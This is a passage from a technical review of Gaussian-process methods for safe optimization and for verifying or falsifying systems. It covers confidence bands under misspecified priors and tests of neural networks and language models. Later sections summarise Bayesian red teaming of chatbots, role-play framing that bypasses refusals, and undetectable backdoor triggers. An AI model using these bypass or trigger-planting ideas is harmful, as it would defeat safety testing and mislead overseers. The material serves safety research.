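The best measurements of these errors come from safe optimization, which tunes a running machine without trying any setting that scores below a safety threshold. SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, starts from a setting known to be safe and tries others only when a GP's lower limit, extended to nearby settings with a Lipschitz constant, is above the threshold. Engineers have used it and its variants to tune robots, and researchers have applied it to deep brain stimulation.

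Fiedler and colleagues know of no implementation of SafeOpt or its variants before theirs that used a valid band. Earlier implementations replaced the multiplier βₙ with a constant, usually 2, 3 or 4, which removes the guarantee. Reported applications were still often successful.

To see how often a multiplier of 2 fails, they generated 100 random functions with an RKHS norm of exactly 10 under a squared-exponential kernel. For each function they produced 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements, fitted a GP with the correct kernel and length-scale, and checked whether the band contained the whole function. On average, the band missed part of the function in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882.

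That standard deviation is not far below the largest value possible with this average, about 4,450, which would occur if the band failed on every data set for some functions and on none for the rest. Whether the band held therefore depended mostly on the function and much less on the noise, which is the part that δ covers.

They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with 20 tests per run. The functions again had a true norm of 10. Where the band depended on B, they set δ to 1%.

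| Width of the band | Runs that tried an unsafe input, average | Same, for the worst function | Runs that never got started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier of 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% |
| Valid formula, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% |
| Valid formula, B = 10 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 30.40% |
| Valid formula, B = 20 (too high) | 0 | 0 | 68.34% |

With B = 2.5, the average error rate of 0.859% is within the promised 1%, so a tester who checked only the average would have seen nothing wrong. But the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately, and the error rate for the worst function was 13 times the promised level. Fiedler and colleagues also describe a single function on which 2,862 runs were unsafe with a multiplier of 2 and 1,338 with B = 2.5. These are the worst-case rates in the table, so this function is an extreme example.

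The last column helps explain why engineers use constants. Even with the correct norm bound, almost a third of the runs could not start exploring, because the band was too wide to show that any new input was safe. Doubling B to be cautious raised this share to two thirds. The multiplier of 2 also led to better final settings, on average, than the correct bound.

Another experiment used a Matérn kernel with a length-scale four times too long. Unsafe inputs were reported in 12.57% of all runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. Both rates are far above 1%, but one of them must be wrong, because the worst function cannot have a lower rate than the average.

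All these functions belonged to the kernel's own space, had one input, and came with a valid Lipschitz constant. Real systems guarantee none of these advantages. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) notes reports of safety violations caused by wrong GP parameters, and adds that it is not always clear how to determine those parameters when the function is unknown. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude that nobody can currently ensure the safety of SafeOpt-type methods in practice while it depends on a numerical norm bound. Their alternative, LoSBO, relies on a Lipschitz constant and a noise bound instead.

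### Why the finding carries over to verification

SafeOpt and the verification method of Ghosh and colleagues use the same lower limit on the score, mₙ(w) − βₙσₙ(w). SafeOpt uses it to check whether one more input is safe to try, and the verification method uses it to check whether all of W is safe. If the true score lies below this limit, either check can be wrong.

SafeOpt's error rates do not carry over to certificates. SafeOpt made about 20 decisions per run, each about a single input, whereas a certificate covers every input in W and so can be wrong in more places. But a verifier that follows GP-LCB tests wherever the lower confidence limit is lowest and has to raise that limit above zero everywhere before it stops, so it has more chances to find a failure first. Ghosh and colleagues' multiplier also adds a margin for error when there is more than one predicate, because it contains the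 sum of all the predicates' norm bounds. With ten predicates and an assumed bound of 2 for each, the band remains valid as long as no predicate's norm exceeds 20.

When SafeOpt wrongly classifies an input as safe, it may run the system on that input, and the engineer then sees the failure. A verifier that makes the same mistake stops testing, so the system may not run on the failing input until after deployment.

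### Why a counterexample survives a wrong prior

A counterexample does not depend on the prior, because the tester has run the system at that input and seen it fail. The kernel, B and the length-scale affected only which input the tester chose. If the scores are noisy, a single negative score may be due to noise, but the tester can settle that by repeating the run, which does not require the prior either. An input that the GP only predicts will fail is not a counterexample until the tester runs it and sees it fail.

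In falsification, a poor prior therefore wastes time. The search may take longer than random testing, as it did for one controller with a single GP, or miss the failure altogether. A tester who is only looking for failures can freely use a multiplier of 2, refit the length-scale after every test, or try several kernels in turn.

A certificate depends on the prior because it is a claim about inputs that nobody has run. If the prior is wrong, the certificate may still be true, but the calculation no longer supports it. The tester then knows only that the system passed on the inputs that were run. The zero-failure bound on the failure rate doesn't apply to these tests, because it requires independent random tests and these were chosen using the GP. If the system passed a separate batch of random tests, the tester could use that bound, though it is a weaker claim than the certificate.

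## Whether the assumption can be checked or weakened

Ideally, a tester could start with a cautious assumption and use the scores to justify a stronger one. Suppose a system has one input between 0 and 1, and noise-free tests at intervals of 0.1 from 0 to 1 all score 0.3. If the slope is never steeper than 1, the score can fall by at most 0.05 between adjacent tests, so it is at least 0.25 everywhere. If the slope can be as steep as 10, the score can fall by 0.5 and reach −0.2.

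A band that is valid for every function with slopes of up to 10 must reach down to −0.2 even after eleven equal scores, because one of those functions returns exactly these scores and fails between two tests. The band has to be this wide even if the real score is 0.3 everywhere, so equal scores that look like evidence for the gentler slope cannot narrow it.

More tests narrow the band, but only as fast as the rougher class allows. For noisy tests of a function with one input variable, the best band narrows like n^(−1/3) if the function has a bounded slope and like n^(−2/5) if it has a bounded second derivative, ignoring logarithms. After a million tests, these rates give 0.01 and 0.004. *On adaptive inference and confidence bands* (Hoffmann and Nickl, 2011) proves that no band can be valid for both classes and also narrow at the faster rate whenever the function belongs to the smoother one.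 The proof is for probability densities, and *Adaptive confidence bands in the nonparametric fixed design regression model* (2012) extends the argument to noisy measurements of a function.

Some estimators of a function adapt to its unknown smoothness (Bull, 2011, *Honest adaptive confidence bands and self-similar functions*), but confidence bands cannot. The tester's estimate may therefore be very accurate, but the tester has no valid way to state how accurate it is.

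Searching for failures is similarly easier than certifying their absence. Liu and Singh (2023), in *Adaptation to Misspecified Kernel Regularity in Kernelised Bandits*, proved that a search that does not know the smoothness ν of a Matérn kernel cannot achieve the lowest possible cumulative regret for two different values of ν. With a one-dimensional input, an algorithm that is optimal for ν = 5/2 must have a regret of at least about T^0.81 after T tests on some function with ν = 1/2, where an algorithm that knew ν could achieve about T^0.75. However, they point out that adaptation is possible for simple regret, which measures only how good the search's final answer is and is therefore enough for a tester looking for one bad failure.

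A tester can partly check a band by running the system on fresh random inputs. If the scores are noise-free and 299 in a row lie inside the band, the tester can conclude from the zero-failure bound, with 95% confidence, that the band is wrong on less than 1% of inputs. This check can expose a badly chosen length-scale, but it cannot rule out a narrow dip.

### When a band can adapt

Hoffmann and Nickl also showed that adaptation is possible if and only if the tester excludes functions that belong to the rougher class but lie very close to the smoother one. The tester can then run a statistical test to determine which class the function belongs to, and use the band for that class.

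For safety testing, it excludes functions with the kind of failure that a certificate is supposed to rule out. A score that is 0.3 everywhere except for one narrow dip to −0.2 is close to a constant, and the tests may not be able to tell the two apart. The tester would then have to assume that such scores do not occur.

Bull's condition is self-similarity, meaning that the function is about as rough at small scales as at large ones. The tester can then measure roughness from widely spaced tests and extrapolate to the gaps between them. Bull shows that self-similarity is necessary and sufficient for adaptive bands, and argues that typical functions of a given smoothness have it. Under self-similarity, the tester can also build bands without knowing a bound on the function's norm.

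A jagged curve like a coastline is self-similar. A corner also fits the condition reasonably well, because the change in slope is visible at every scale. A narrow pothole in an otherwise smooth road does not fit, because it can't be detected from the road's shape at large scales. The tester therefore has to know from another source whether a simulator's scores are self-similar.

### Estimating the norm from the tests

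The norm of the posterior mean is a lower bound on the norm of the true score. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, try to turn this into an upper bound. Their algorithm, a variant of SafeOpt, uses a neural network to predict the true norm from the norm of the posterior mean and the density of the tests. They train the network on artificial functions whose norms they know.

Since the prediction may be too low, PACSBO compares it with the norms of many random functions that fit the observed scores. The bound B must be at least the average of these norms plus a margin for sampling error. If B is still too low after a set number of random functions, PACSBO multiplies it by a safety factor.

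The guarantee assumes that the true norm is no larger than the average norm of the random functions, and that average depends on how the algorithm generates them. Each random function is a sum of N copies of the kernel. The algorithm places n of them at the tested inputs, with weights that make the function fit the scores. It places the others at random, with random weights between −a and a. For noise-free scores, the average squared norm works out as

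‖mₙ‖² + (N − n)(a²/3)v,

where v is the average posterior variance over the input range. The first term comes from the observed scores. The second represents surprises between the tests, and its size depends on N and a, which the tester chooses.

In the earlier example of a false certificate, the true norm was 2.24 and the tester assumed B = 1.5. With N = 100 and a = 1, the square root of this formula is 2.7, which would have been high enough to prevent the mistake. With a = 0.3, it is 1.5, and the tester would probably make the same mistake. The tester cannot tell from the two observed scores which value of a is right.

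Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fails for some functions, especially if the norm is very large, the tests are few and *a* is too small. In one experiment they set *a* to only 0.04 for a function with a norm of 2. The algorithm still avoided unsafe inputs, but they note that the formal guarantee means little at such a setting, so this success was probably due to the neural network.

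Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, replace the average with a high percentile. With their settings, the algorithm generates 1,000 random functions, discards the 78 or so with the largest norms, and takes the next largest norm as B. The neural network can only raise this value. With 99% confidence, B then has at least a 90% probability of being high enough. The tester can raise the 90% by generating more random functions, without running the system.

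In a trial on 200 functions, B was too low only twice. But the functions were random sums of kernel copies, so the trial did not cover a smooth function with one hidden spike.

The theorem assumes that the true norm is drawn from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues concede that, because the true function is fixed, their assumption imposes a prior on it and essentially puts them in the Bayesian setting. A tester who estimates the norm this way therefore gives up the norm-bound assumption's guarantee about one particular controller.

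The 2025 algorithm also estimates separate norms in small cubes around the tested inputs, much as Part-X fits a separate GP in each box, so a rough region does not widen the band elsewhere. This helps SafeOpt more than a verifier, because SafeOpt is designed to stay within safe regions and the roughest behaviour is often in unsafe ones. For example, a system that multiplies its error by 0.9999 at every step settles, while one that multiplies it by 1.0001 diverges. A verifier has to cover all of W, including the region where the behaviour changes from settling to diverging.

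### Using a Lipschitz constant instead

Fiedler and colleagues avoid the norm altogether in their algorithm LoSBO. It counts an input w as safe if an earlier test at some input wᵢ gave a score yᵢ for which

yᵢ − E − L·d(w, wᵢ) ≥ h.

Here h is the safety threshold, L is a Lipschitz constant of the true score, and E is the largest possible size of the noise. If L and E are correct, every input that the algorithm tries is safe with certainty. A GP still chooses the next test, but its errors cannot make an unsafe input count as safe. The engineer can therefore adjust the kernel, the length-scale and the multiplier without weakening the safety guarantee.

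In the experiments where SafeOpt with a correct norm bound failed to start exploring in 30% of runs, LoSBO failed in only 0.018%. LoSBO never tried an unsafe input, and its final settings achieved 91% of the best possible result on average, compared with 82% for SafeOpt. But Fiedler and colleagues calculated the Lipschitz constant by evaluating the true function on a fine grid and adding 10%, which a tester with a slow black-box simulator cannot do.

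A verifier can likewise use the GP to choose the tests and count an input w as verified only if yᵢ − E − L·d(w, wᵢ) is above zero for some test i. However, a Lipschitz certificate can require far more tests than one based on a smooth kernel when there are many inputs.

Tokmak and colleagues object in both papers that the Lipschitz constant L is usually unknown too, and in the 2025 paper they consider it about as hard to estimate as the norm. Fiedler and colleagues reply that L at least has a plain meaning, which engineers can relate to what they know about the system's sensitivity. They reject estimating L from data because, in safe optimization, the measurements used for the estimate would already have to be safe. That objection does not apply to a tester using a simulator, where a crash does no harm. However, the steepest slope between tested inputs is only a lower bound on L, just as the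 norm of the posterior mean is a lower bound on the true norm.

Engineers' knowledge of sensitivity may also be hard to turn into a useful L. They may know how much a small disturbance can grow in a single time step, but the score depends on the whole run. If a disturbance can grow by up to 10% per step, the bound on its growth over 100 steps is a factor of nearly 14,000. A Lipschitz constant that large would be valid, but a tester could verify almost nothing with it.

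LoSBO's proof also works with a weaker condition than a Lipschitz constant. The score must change by at most φ(d) over a distance d, where φ is a known function that rises continuously from zero. This condition still excludes scores that jump, but it covers the landing speed of a package dropped from height h, √(2gh), which has no Lipschitz constant but satisfies the condition with φ(d) = √(2gd).

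### A band for a range of length-scales

A tester who is unsure only about the length-scale can use a band that covers a range of length-scales. Capone and colleagues derive one under the random-draw assumption. They show that the posterior standard deviation for any length-scale in the range is at most γ times the one for the shortest. With one input variable, γ is the square root of the ratio of the longest length-scale to the shortest. With several, it is the product of these square roots, one for each variable. To get the band, they multiply the standard deviation for the shortest length-scale by γ and allow for differences between the posterior means for different length-scales.

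To find the range, the tester starts with a prior distribution over length-scales, updates it with the observed scores, and takes an interval that contains, for example, 95% of the updated probability. The guarantee therefore assumes that the score is a draw from a GP whose length-scale was itself drawn from that prior.

With few tests, the range of length-scales depends mostly on the prior. In the example with scores of 1 at inputs 0 and 2, let the noise have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the prior is uniform on length-scales from 0 to 10, the shortest interval with 95% of the probability begins at 1.7. If the prior is uniform from 0 to 100, the interval begins at about 12. The failing system in the earlier false certificate had a length-scale of 1, which is outside both intervals.

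The theorem's multiplier is also too large to be useful here. For length-scales from 1.7 to 10, the band at input 1 extends more than 20 on either side of a mean of about 1. Most of that width comes from the allowance for differences between the posterior means. Capone and colleagues say the tester can reduce this allowance by computing the differences directly.

In their experiments, they used a small constant instead of the theoretical multipliers, which they call very high. Their large improvement over an ordinary fitted GP on the robot-arm data therefore supports using a shorter length-scale but does not test the theorem. Averaging over all plausible length-scales, a common alternative, still missed 76% of the held-out values on the same data, compared with 8% for their method. More training data did not always help their method, whose miss rate on Boston house prices rose from 19% with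 50 training points to 35% with 450.

Capone and colleagues see no direct equivalent of their approach when the function is fixed and has a bounded norm, because a distribution over length-scales does not fit that setting.

### A band that is valid under a wrong prior

Neiswanger and Ramdas (2020), in *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes*, do not assume that the prior is right. For any candidate function f, they compute the ratio

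Rₙ(f) = (prior density at f) / (posterior density at f).

This equals the average probability of the observed scores under functions drawn from the prior, divided by their probability under f. The ratio is large when many functions from the prior fit the scores better than f does.

For the true function, the ratio behaves like the combined wealth of the gamblers in the earlier betting argument, so the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, whichever tests the tester chooses to run. The tester can therefore discard every function whose ratio is 20 or more, with at least a 95% probability of never discarding the true one. A bad prior leaves more functions in the remaining set, but the guarantee still holds.

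In one simulation, Neiswanger and Ramdas drew a function from a prior with a length-scale of 1 and analysed it with a length-scale of 3. After three tests, the ordinary posterior band was already narrow and wrong, and it was still wrong after 60. Their own band started very wide and narrowed with more tests.

However, Rₙ(f) depends only on the values of f at the tested inputs, so two functions that agree there have the same ratio, however much they differ elsewhere. The method protects the tester from misinterpreting noise, but it does not limit how far the score can fall between tested inputs. Neiswanger and Ramdas therefore require the true function to belong to a restricted class, which the tester could define with a norm bound or a Lipschitz constant.

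Neiswanger and Ramdas restrict the class indirectly in their experiments. They replace the prior in the numerator with one whose variance is 1% larger, which adds a penalty that grows with the squared norm of f. In the two-test example with noise of standard deviation 0.1, a function that fits both scores exactly stays in the set if its norm is below about 41, so the lower limit at input 1 is below −23. If the variance were 100% larger, the norm bound would be about 6. The tester has to choose this percentage, and Neiswanger and Ramdas leave open how to do so automatically.

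The noise model also has to be right. When the true noise was twice as large as assumed, the band began to fail. A version that gives less weight to each score did better, but the researchers consider it unfinished until there is a way to choose the weight from the data.

### Scores that almost belong to the class

A tester can also assume that the score is close to a function with a small norm, even if the score itself does not have one. Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, assume that the true score f is within ε of some function with norm at most B at every input. This allows functions with corners, such as the sine-cosine function.

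The tester observes scores from f, so the posterior mean differs from the one that the smooth approximation would have produced. The mean at w is a weighted sum of the scores, with weights c₁, …, cₙ, and each score is off by at most ε. The mean is therefore off by at most ε(|c₁| + … + |cₙ|). This sum is at most √n times the square root of c₁² + … + cₙ², which in turn is at most σₙ(w)/√λ. Adding ε for the distance between f and its approximation gives the band

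|f(w) − mₙ(w)| ≤ (βₙ + ε√(n/λ))σₙ(w) + ε.

With ε = 0.01, 400 tests and λ = 0.01, the multiplier increases by 2, and the tester adds another 0.01 to the band. The tester can often get a smaller allowance by summing the absolute weights directly. In the noise-free two-test example, the weights at input 1 are 0.534 each, so the mean there is off by at most 1.07ε. Adding the further ε gives a total allowance of 2.07ε, or about 0.02.

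The tester still has to know both ε and B, and cannot learn from the tests how large B must be for a given ε. The assumption does not help with large jumps. If a score jumps from 1 to −1, every continuous function differs from it by at least 1 somewhere, so ε must be at least 1. The band is then too wide to verify an input with a score of 1.

Bogunovic and Krause also give a search algorithm that does not require a value for ε. It repeatedly tests the most uncertain input and periodically discards inputs that look clearly worse than others. It calculates its bands as if ε were zero, so they may be wrong and it can discard the best input. But Bogunovic and Krause prove that a nearly optimal input always remains, and that the regret is about as low as if ε were known. A tester could use this method to search for the lowest score, but could not use its bands as a certificate.

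### Whether sharper regret bounds help

In the regret bound of Bogunovic and Krause, misspecification adds about ε√γₙ per test. For a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2, six inputs and 10,000 tests, that is about 12ε, ignoring constants and logarithms. Maran and Szepesvári reduce this to about ε, apart from logarithms, for kernels that include the Matérn family. Their algorithm splits the input space into regions as tests accumulate and fits a separate GP in each. The allowance for misspecification in a region then depends only on the number of tests in that region. If 400 tests fall evenly into 16 regions, with ε and λ as before, the allowance is half a standard deviation instead of two. However, each GP is then fitted to only 25 tests, so its standard deviation may be larger.

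Their regret bound does not give a tester a certificate, because the published version omits the constants. With those constants, a tester could divide the bound on total regret by the number of tests to calculate how far, at most, the true minimum can lie below the best score found. The algorithm also takes ε and B as inputs, so the tester has to know them in advance.

A second result is closer to a confidence band. It applies when the tester draws the inputs independently at random, and it bounds the error of the estimate at any one input chosen in advance. The bound multiplies ε by the Lebesgue constant, which measures how much the fitting procedure can amplify a small error in the scores, much like the sum of absolute weights above. Maran and Szepesvári prove that for some kernels this constant grows only logarithmically with one input, and like a power of a logarithm with several.

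With many inputs, this improvement appears only at enormous numbers of tests. For m inputs, the logarithm is raised to the power 2m − 1, which is 11 for six inputs. With 10,000 tests and λ = 1, the logarithm is about 9.2, and its eleventh power is about 4 × 10¹⁰. The older bound, which grows like a square root, is at most 100 in the same case. The result also requires kernels whose basic patterns behave like sine waves. Ordinary Matérn and squared-exponential kernels on a bounded range do not automatically meet this condition. Their periodic versions do, and differ little from the originals if the period is long compared with the range and the length-scale.

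A tester could turn the second result into a certificate by applying it to every point of a fine grid, dividing the error probability among the points, and using a Lipschitz constant to bound the true score between them. The tester would have to know ε, a norm bound for the smooth approximation, and the Lipschitz constant.

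## Neural networks and language models as the system under test

To certify a system, a tester must justify a norm bound, a length-scale or a Lipschitz constant that tests cannot establish. For a neural network, how hard this is depends on what the tester treats as the input. A runway detector's input could be an angle and a distance, as in the work of Moss and colleagues, or the value of every pixel in the camera image. A chatbot's input is text, and two texts have no obvious distance between them until an embedding model, usually a separate neural network, turns each into a list of numbers.

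### A few physical parameters

Quantities such as speed, distance and wind are the easiest inputs to handle. There are usually only a few, and much of a car's or robot arm's behavior changes gradually with them, even if a network makes the decisions. The learned controllers in Reacher and Mountain Car, where testing with separate GPs found many failures, had inputs of this kind.

In *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025) searched for failures of a motion planner that follows or overtakes a slower car on a straight two-lane road. The planner solves an optimization problem at each step and is not a neural network, but a tester could search the same inputs when testing a learned driver. A full grid of 1,331 simulations over three inputs (the two cars' speeds and the gap between them) contained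 56 in which the car left the road and 52 in which the planner found no solution at the start. The versions of the GP search that always found both kinds of failure needed fewer than 100 simulations on average.

Running the grid in random order would find both kinds after about 36 simulations on average. Awasthi and colleagues present their result as needing far fewer simulations than the full grid, but they report no random search, so it is unclear how much the GP helped.

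The experiment is more informative about the choice of score. One score was the car's largest sideways displacement, with values above 3.5 m counted as failures. When the planner found no solution, the car never moved, so the displacement stayed at its starting value of 1.75 m. The GP therefore received scores well within the safe range for these failures. With this score and a greedy rule for choosing tests, five of ten runs missed one kind of failure. With six inputs, one run needed 472 simulations to find a case without a solution, although such cases made up 3.6% of the grid. Alternating between displacement and a yes-or-no score for planner failure worked better. The experiment aimed to find failures faster and gives no guarantee about untried inputs.

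In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) adapted π₀, a general-purpose neural network for robots, to three tabletop tasks and tested it on real hardware. They ran all 2,331 feasible combinations of object position, table height and camera viewpoint, at about a minute each. They then replayed these results to compare ways of choosing 100 trials. A statistical model with actively chosen trials typically needed 20 to 40 fewer trials than random testing to reach the same accuracy.

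Liao and colleagues tried three types of model, including a GP, and an ensemble of neural networks did best overall. They also found that the effects of changing several factors roughly added up, as an additive kernel assumes. They aimed to map performance accurately and claim no guarantee. Their scores would not suit a certificate anyway, because they don't show by how much a run passed. Although failed attempts get partial credit for progress, every success gets the same top score.

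### Pixels

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and under most of the earlier assumptions a worst-case guarantee was already out of reach with a hundred inputs. Small changes to many pixels can also add up. Suppose a detector's score falls by at most 0.01 when any single value goes from its minimum to its maximum. Moving every value by one step out of 255, which nobody would notice, can still lower the score by 5.9. Attacks on image classifiers similarly choose the direction of each tiny change so that the effects accumulate.

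A tester can search over a few scene parameters, such as the angle and distance to a runway, instead of over individual pixels. Any result then covers only the images that the renderer produces from those parameters, not those images with a few pixels altered.

### Text and its embedding

With text, the tester applies the kernel to embeddings. If c(u) is the embedding of a prompt u, the prior covariance between the scores of two prompts u and u′ is k(c(u), c(u′)). This assumes that the score varies smoothly with the embedding. It also assumes that the embedding model places two prompts close together only if the system under test responds to them similarly, although the embedding model was not trained to do that.

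In *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) used such a GP to look for prompts that lead a chatbot to reply offensively, a method they called Bayesian red teaming. A classifier scores each reply, and the search combines a Matérn kernel with expected improvement and a penalty for failures that resemble earlier ones. One version picks prompts from a large pool, and another also replaces a few words in them. The table shows the share of 20,000 queries that produced an offensive reply from BlenderBot-3B, an early open chatbot. The second column is for a simple rule that uses no GP and tries the most offensive prompts in the pool first.

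| Pool of prompts | Random | Most offensive first | GP, pool only | GP with word edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by the model Bloom | 0.8% | 7.8% | 10.3% | 39.1% |
| Generated by the model OPT-66B | 4.2% | 41.5% | 11.4% | 70.8% |
| ConvAI2 dialogues | 1.1% | 4.8% | 4.3% | 44.0% |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 2.8% | 6.5% | 7.0% | 41.3% |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 25.2% | 57.2% | 50.2% | 65.2% |

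The GP beat random testing on every pool, but the simple rule beat the GP on three of the five when neither edited the prompts. The rule requires a classifier to score the whole pool first, which takes little compute compared with querying a large chatbot. When Lee and colleagues gave the GP the prompt's offensiveness score as an extra input, it matched or beat the rule on all five pools. The score thus added information that the GP could not easily use from the sentence embedding alone. These results show that the GP can find failures faster, but Lee and colleagues claim no guarantee.

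Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, applied GPs to newer language models and compared two ways of building the kernel. The first uses text embeddings. The second uses other models' past results instead, so two questions have high covariance if the same models tend to fail both. They estimated the failure rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash on nine benchmarks, using 1% of each benchmark's questions.

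The kernel built from other models' results gave a smaller error than random sampling on all nine benchmarks. The kernel on unmodified embeddings did worse than random sampling on seven when the prior mean came from other models, and on three when the prior mean was a constant 0.5. On these benchmarks, other models' results were therefore a much better guide than how similar the questions were.

Embeddings were more useful for finding individual failures. On a reasoning benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 48% of the questions that the embedding GP chose from a pool, compared with 17% of randomly chosen questions. On school mathematics, the figures were 30% and 7%.

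Huang and colleagues also prove a theorem about the average score over a benchmark, not the score on each input. It assumes that the scores of the earlier models and the new one are draws from the same GP, and it bounds the error from estimating that GP. With 1,000 questions, 15 earlier models, one test and a prior variance of 0.25, the 95% bound allows an error of more than 200 on a score between 0 and 1. They acknowledge that the number of earlier models has to grow faster than the number of questions for the bound to be informative. In practice, including unsuitable earlier models increased the error by up to 100 times, so ProEval selects models that behave similarly and gives no estimate if it finds fewer than three.

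A tester who only needs to bound the average risk can get a guarantee without assuming smoothness, though a low average doesn't rule out terrible behaviour on a few prompts. *CELEUS* (2026) bounds the average with an e-process, a betting argument related to the one behind the confidence bands, and uses a second model's predictions to reduce the number of evaluations. On a test of toxic text generation, it needed 29% fewer evaluations than an earlier e-process method to reach the same precision.

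### Describing images in words

*AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025) uses text embeddings to test image-recognition systems. A language model chooses one keyword from each of several categories, and a converter turns the description into an image, which the system under test passes or fails. A separate GP for each category learns which keywords are associated with failure, and at a fixed share of steps the GPs override the language model's choice of test.

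Their first subject was a small network that recognizes coloured digits, with 100 combinations of digit and colour. They removed one digit, one colour or ten random combinations from its training data and checked how quickly the search found the resulting failures. The search worked best for the missing colour and worst for the random combinations. Martin and colleagues attribute the difference between digits and colours to the embeddings, which were closer together for digits. The embedding model represented 7 as very similar to the other digits, although the network had not been trained on any 7s and could not recognize them.

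The random combinations are also hard because a separate GP for each category can learn that a digit or a colour is risky, but not that green causes failures only when the digit is 4. Additive kernels have the same weakness.

The second subject was a system that detects other aircraft in camera images. Five categories, including cloud cover, season and background, gave 1,440 possible image descriptions. The search found failures faster when the GPs guided some of the tests than when those tests were random. Martin and colleagues also say that their algorithm guarantees coverage of the input space, in the sense that it eventually tries every description on a finite list. Each description fits countless images, and a system that passes on one foggy winter afternoon may fail on another, so this guarantee differs from a confidence band that covers every image.

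### Single words and planted triggers

Bayesian red teaming provides evidence against smoothness. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues removed the offensive prompts from two pools and required edited prompts to be inoffensive. Random prompts then caused offensive replies 0.6% and 0.8% of the time. With word edits and the extra offensiveness input, the rates were 15.6% and 21.2%. Replacing a few words could turn a prompt that passed into one that failed, even though the classifier rated both inoffensive.

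Models trained to refuse harmful requests can be just as sensitive. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) describes how wrapping a request in a role-play or a hypothetical story can bypass a refusal. Some sharp changes in behaviour are also correct, because a single word can make a harmless request dangerous. The model then has to switch from helping to refusing, and if it doesn't, the safety score drops abruptly.

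A function with such drops must have a large norm under the kernel. If replacing one word moves the embedding by a tenth of a length-scale and changes the score from 1 to −1, the norm under a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 must be at least 12.2. A hundred such pairs of inputs, with the pairs far from one another, raise this minimum to about 122. Embeddings often have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, though Huang and colleagues compressed them to 16 in one comparison. Even in 16 dimensions, the lower bound from hidden dips is roughly 10²² tests, ignoring constants, if each dimension spans one length-scale and the safe system scores 1 everywhere.

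An attacker may also create a dip on purpose by planting a trigger, or backdoor, which is a secret pattern that makes a model misbehave while it acts normally on all other inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant triggers that no efficient black-box test can detect. A GP prior does not get around this. If a true norm bound let a tester find the trigger or rule it out with a feasible number of tests, the trigger would be detectable. Any norm bound small enough to allow this must therefore be false for such a system.

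Attackers commonly plant backdoor triggers by poisoning training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that when a trigger enters a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples, a defender who has the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule that defines the trigger. A black-box tester doesn't have the weights and usually has no examples of the trigger either.

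### Whether averaging makes the score smoother

Part of the sharpness comes from reducing the model's behaviour to one decision. A language model assigns probabilities to possible replies. If the probability of refusing a harmful request falls from 51% to 49%, the most likely reply changes from a refusal to an answer, and a yes-or-no score for that reply jumps. But the average score over many sampled replies changes by only two percentage points.

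*Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (2026) defines a safety score for AI agents, which take a series of actions with software tools. The score is the share of probability that falls on safe courses of action, among those within the search budget, and it replaces the usual verdict from one or a few runs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) likewise estimates the probability of harmful outputs from a language model.

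The driving experiments support using graded scores in a search. With displacement as the score, the GP could learn which situations were getting worse before the car left the road, whereas the yes-or-no score gave it nothing to learn from until the first failure. But graded scores do not solve the problems with certification, for several reasons.

Averaging smooths out near-ties, but if one word changes the probability of refusal from 99% to 1%, the average score drops almost as sharply as the decision changes. Averaging also changes the specification, because a tester who used to require that no reply be harmful now has to name an acceptable rate of harm, such as 1%. If p is the probability of harm, the score becomes 0.01 − p, so even a perfect model has a margin of only 0.01. Showing with 95% confidence that p is below 1% at a single prompt takes 299 samples with no harmful replies, and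 the tester needs similar evidence throughout the input space.

The grade may not measure a margin of safety. A classifier's score often reflects its confidence that a reply is offensive rather than how close the model came to giving a worse one. Scores based on embeddings have a related problem. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (2026) points out that examples of safe responses show where such responses lie in the embedding, but not in which direction safety increases.

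Grader errors also affect falsification, because a counterexample is genuine only if the grader is right. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier can flag harmless replies. Huang and colleagues checked 80 generated questions by hand and found that the model supplying the reference answers got 10% wrong.

### The method on a scale of guarantees

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) ranks verification methods from Level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to Level 10, a proof short enough for people to read and check. It treats Level 8 or above as necessary for strong guarantees. The table paraphrases the levels closest to what a GP can offer.

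| Level | What it requires | Closest use of a GP |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | An automated tool chooses new tests based on the system's earlier responses | Search for failures |
| 6 | The procedure would eventually cover every possible input if it ran forever | Always testing the most uncertain input, with a fixed Matérn kernel |
| 8 | A formula also shows how much remains uncovered after a finite time | Bounds on the width of the band after n tests |
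| 9 | The true probability of failure is never above the stated bound | Noise-free certificate with a correct norm bound |

The match at Levels 6 and 8 is only partial, because Dalrymple and colleagues also expect methods at those levels to examine the system's internal states, which a black-box tester can't do.

The same software running the same tests can be at Level 9 or Level 4, depending on whether B is correct. With noisy scores, the tests fall just short of Level 9 even if B is correct, because the certificate can still be wrong with probability up to δ. Bayesian red teaming and the driving study are at Level 4. AutoODD's claim of eventual coverage resembles Level 6, but it applies only to its list of descriptions.

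### A proof about a simulator

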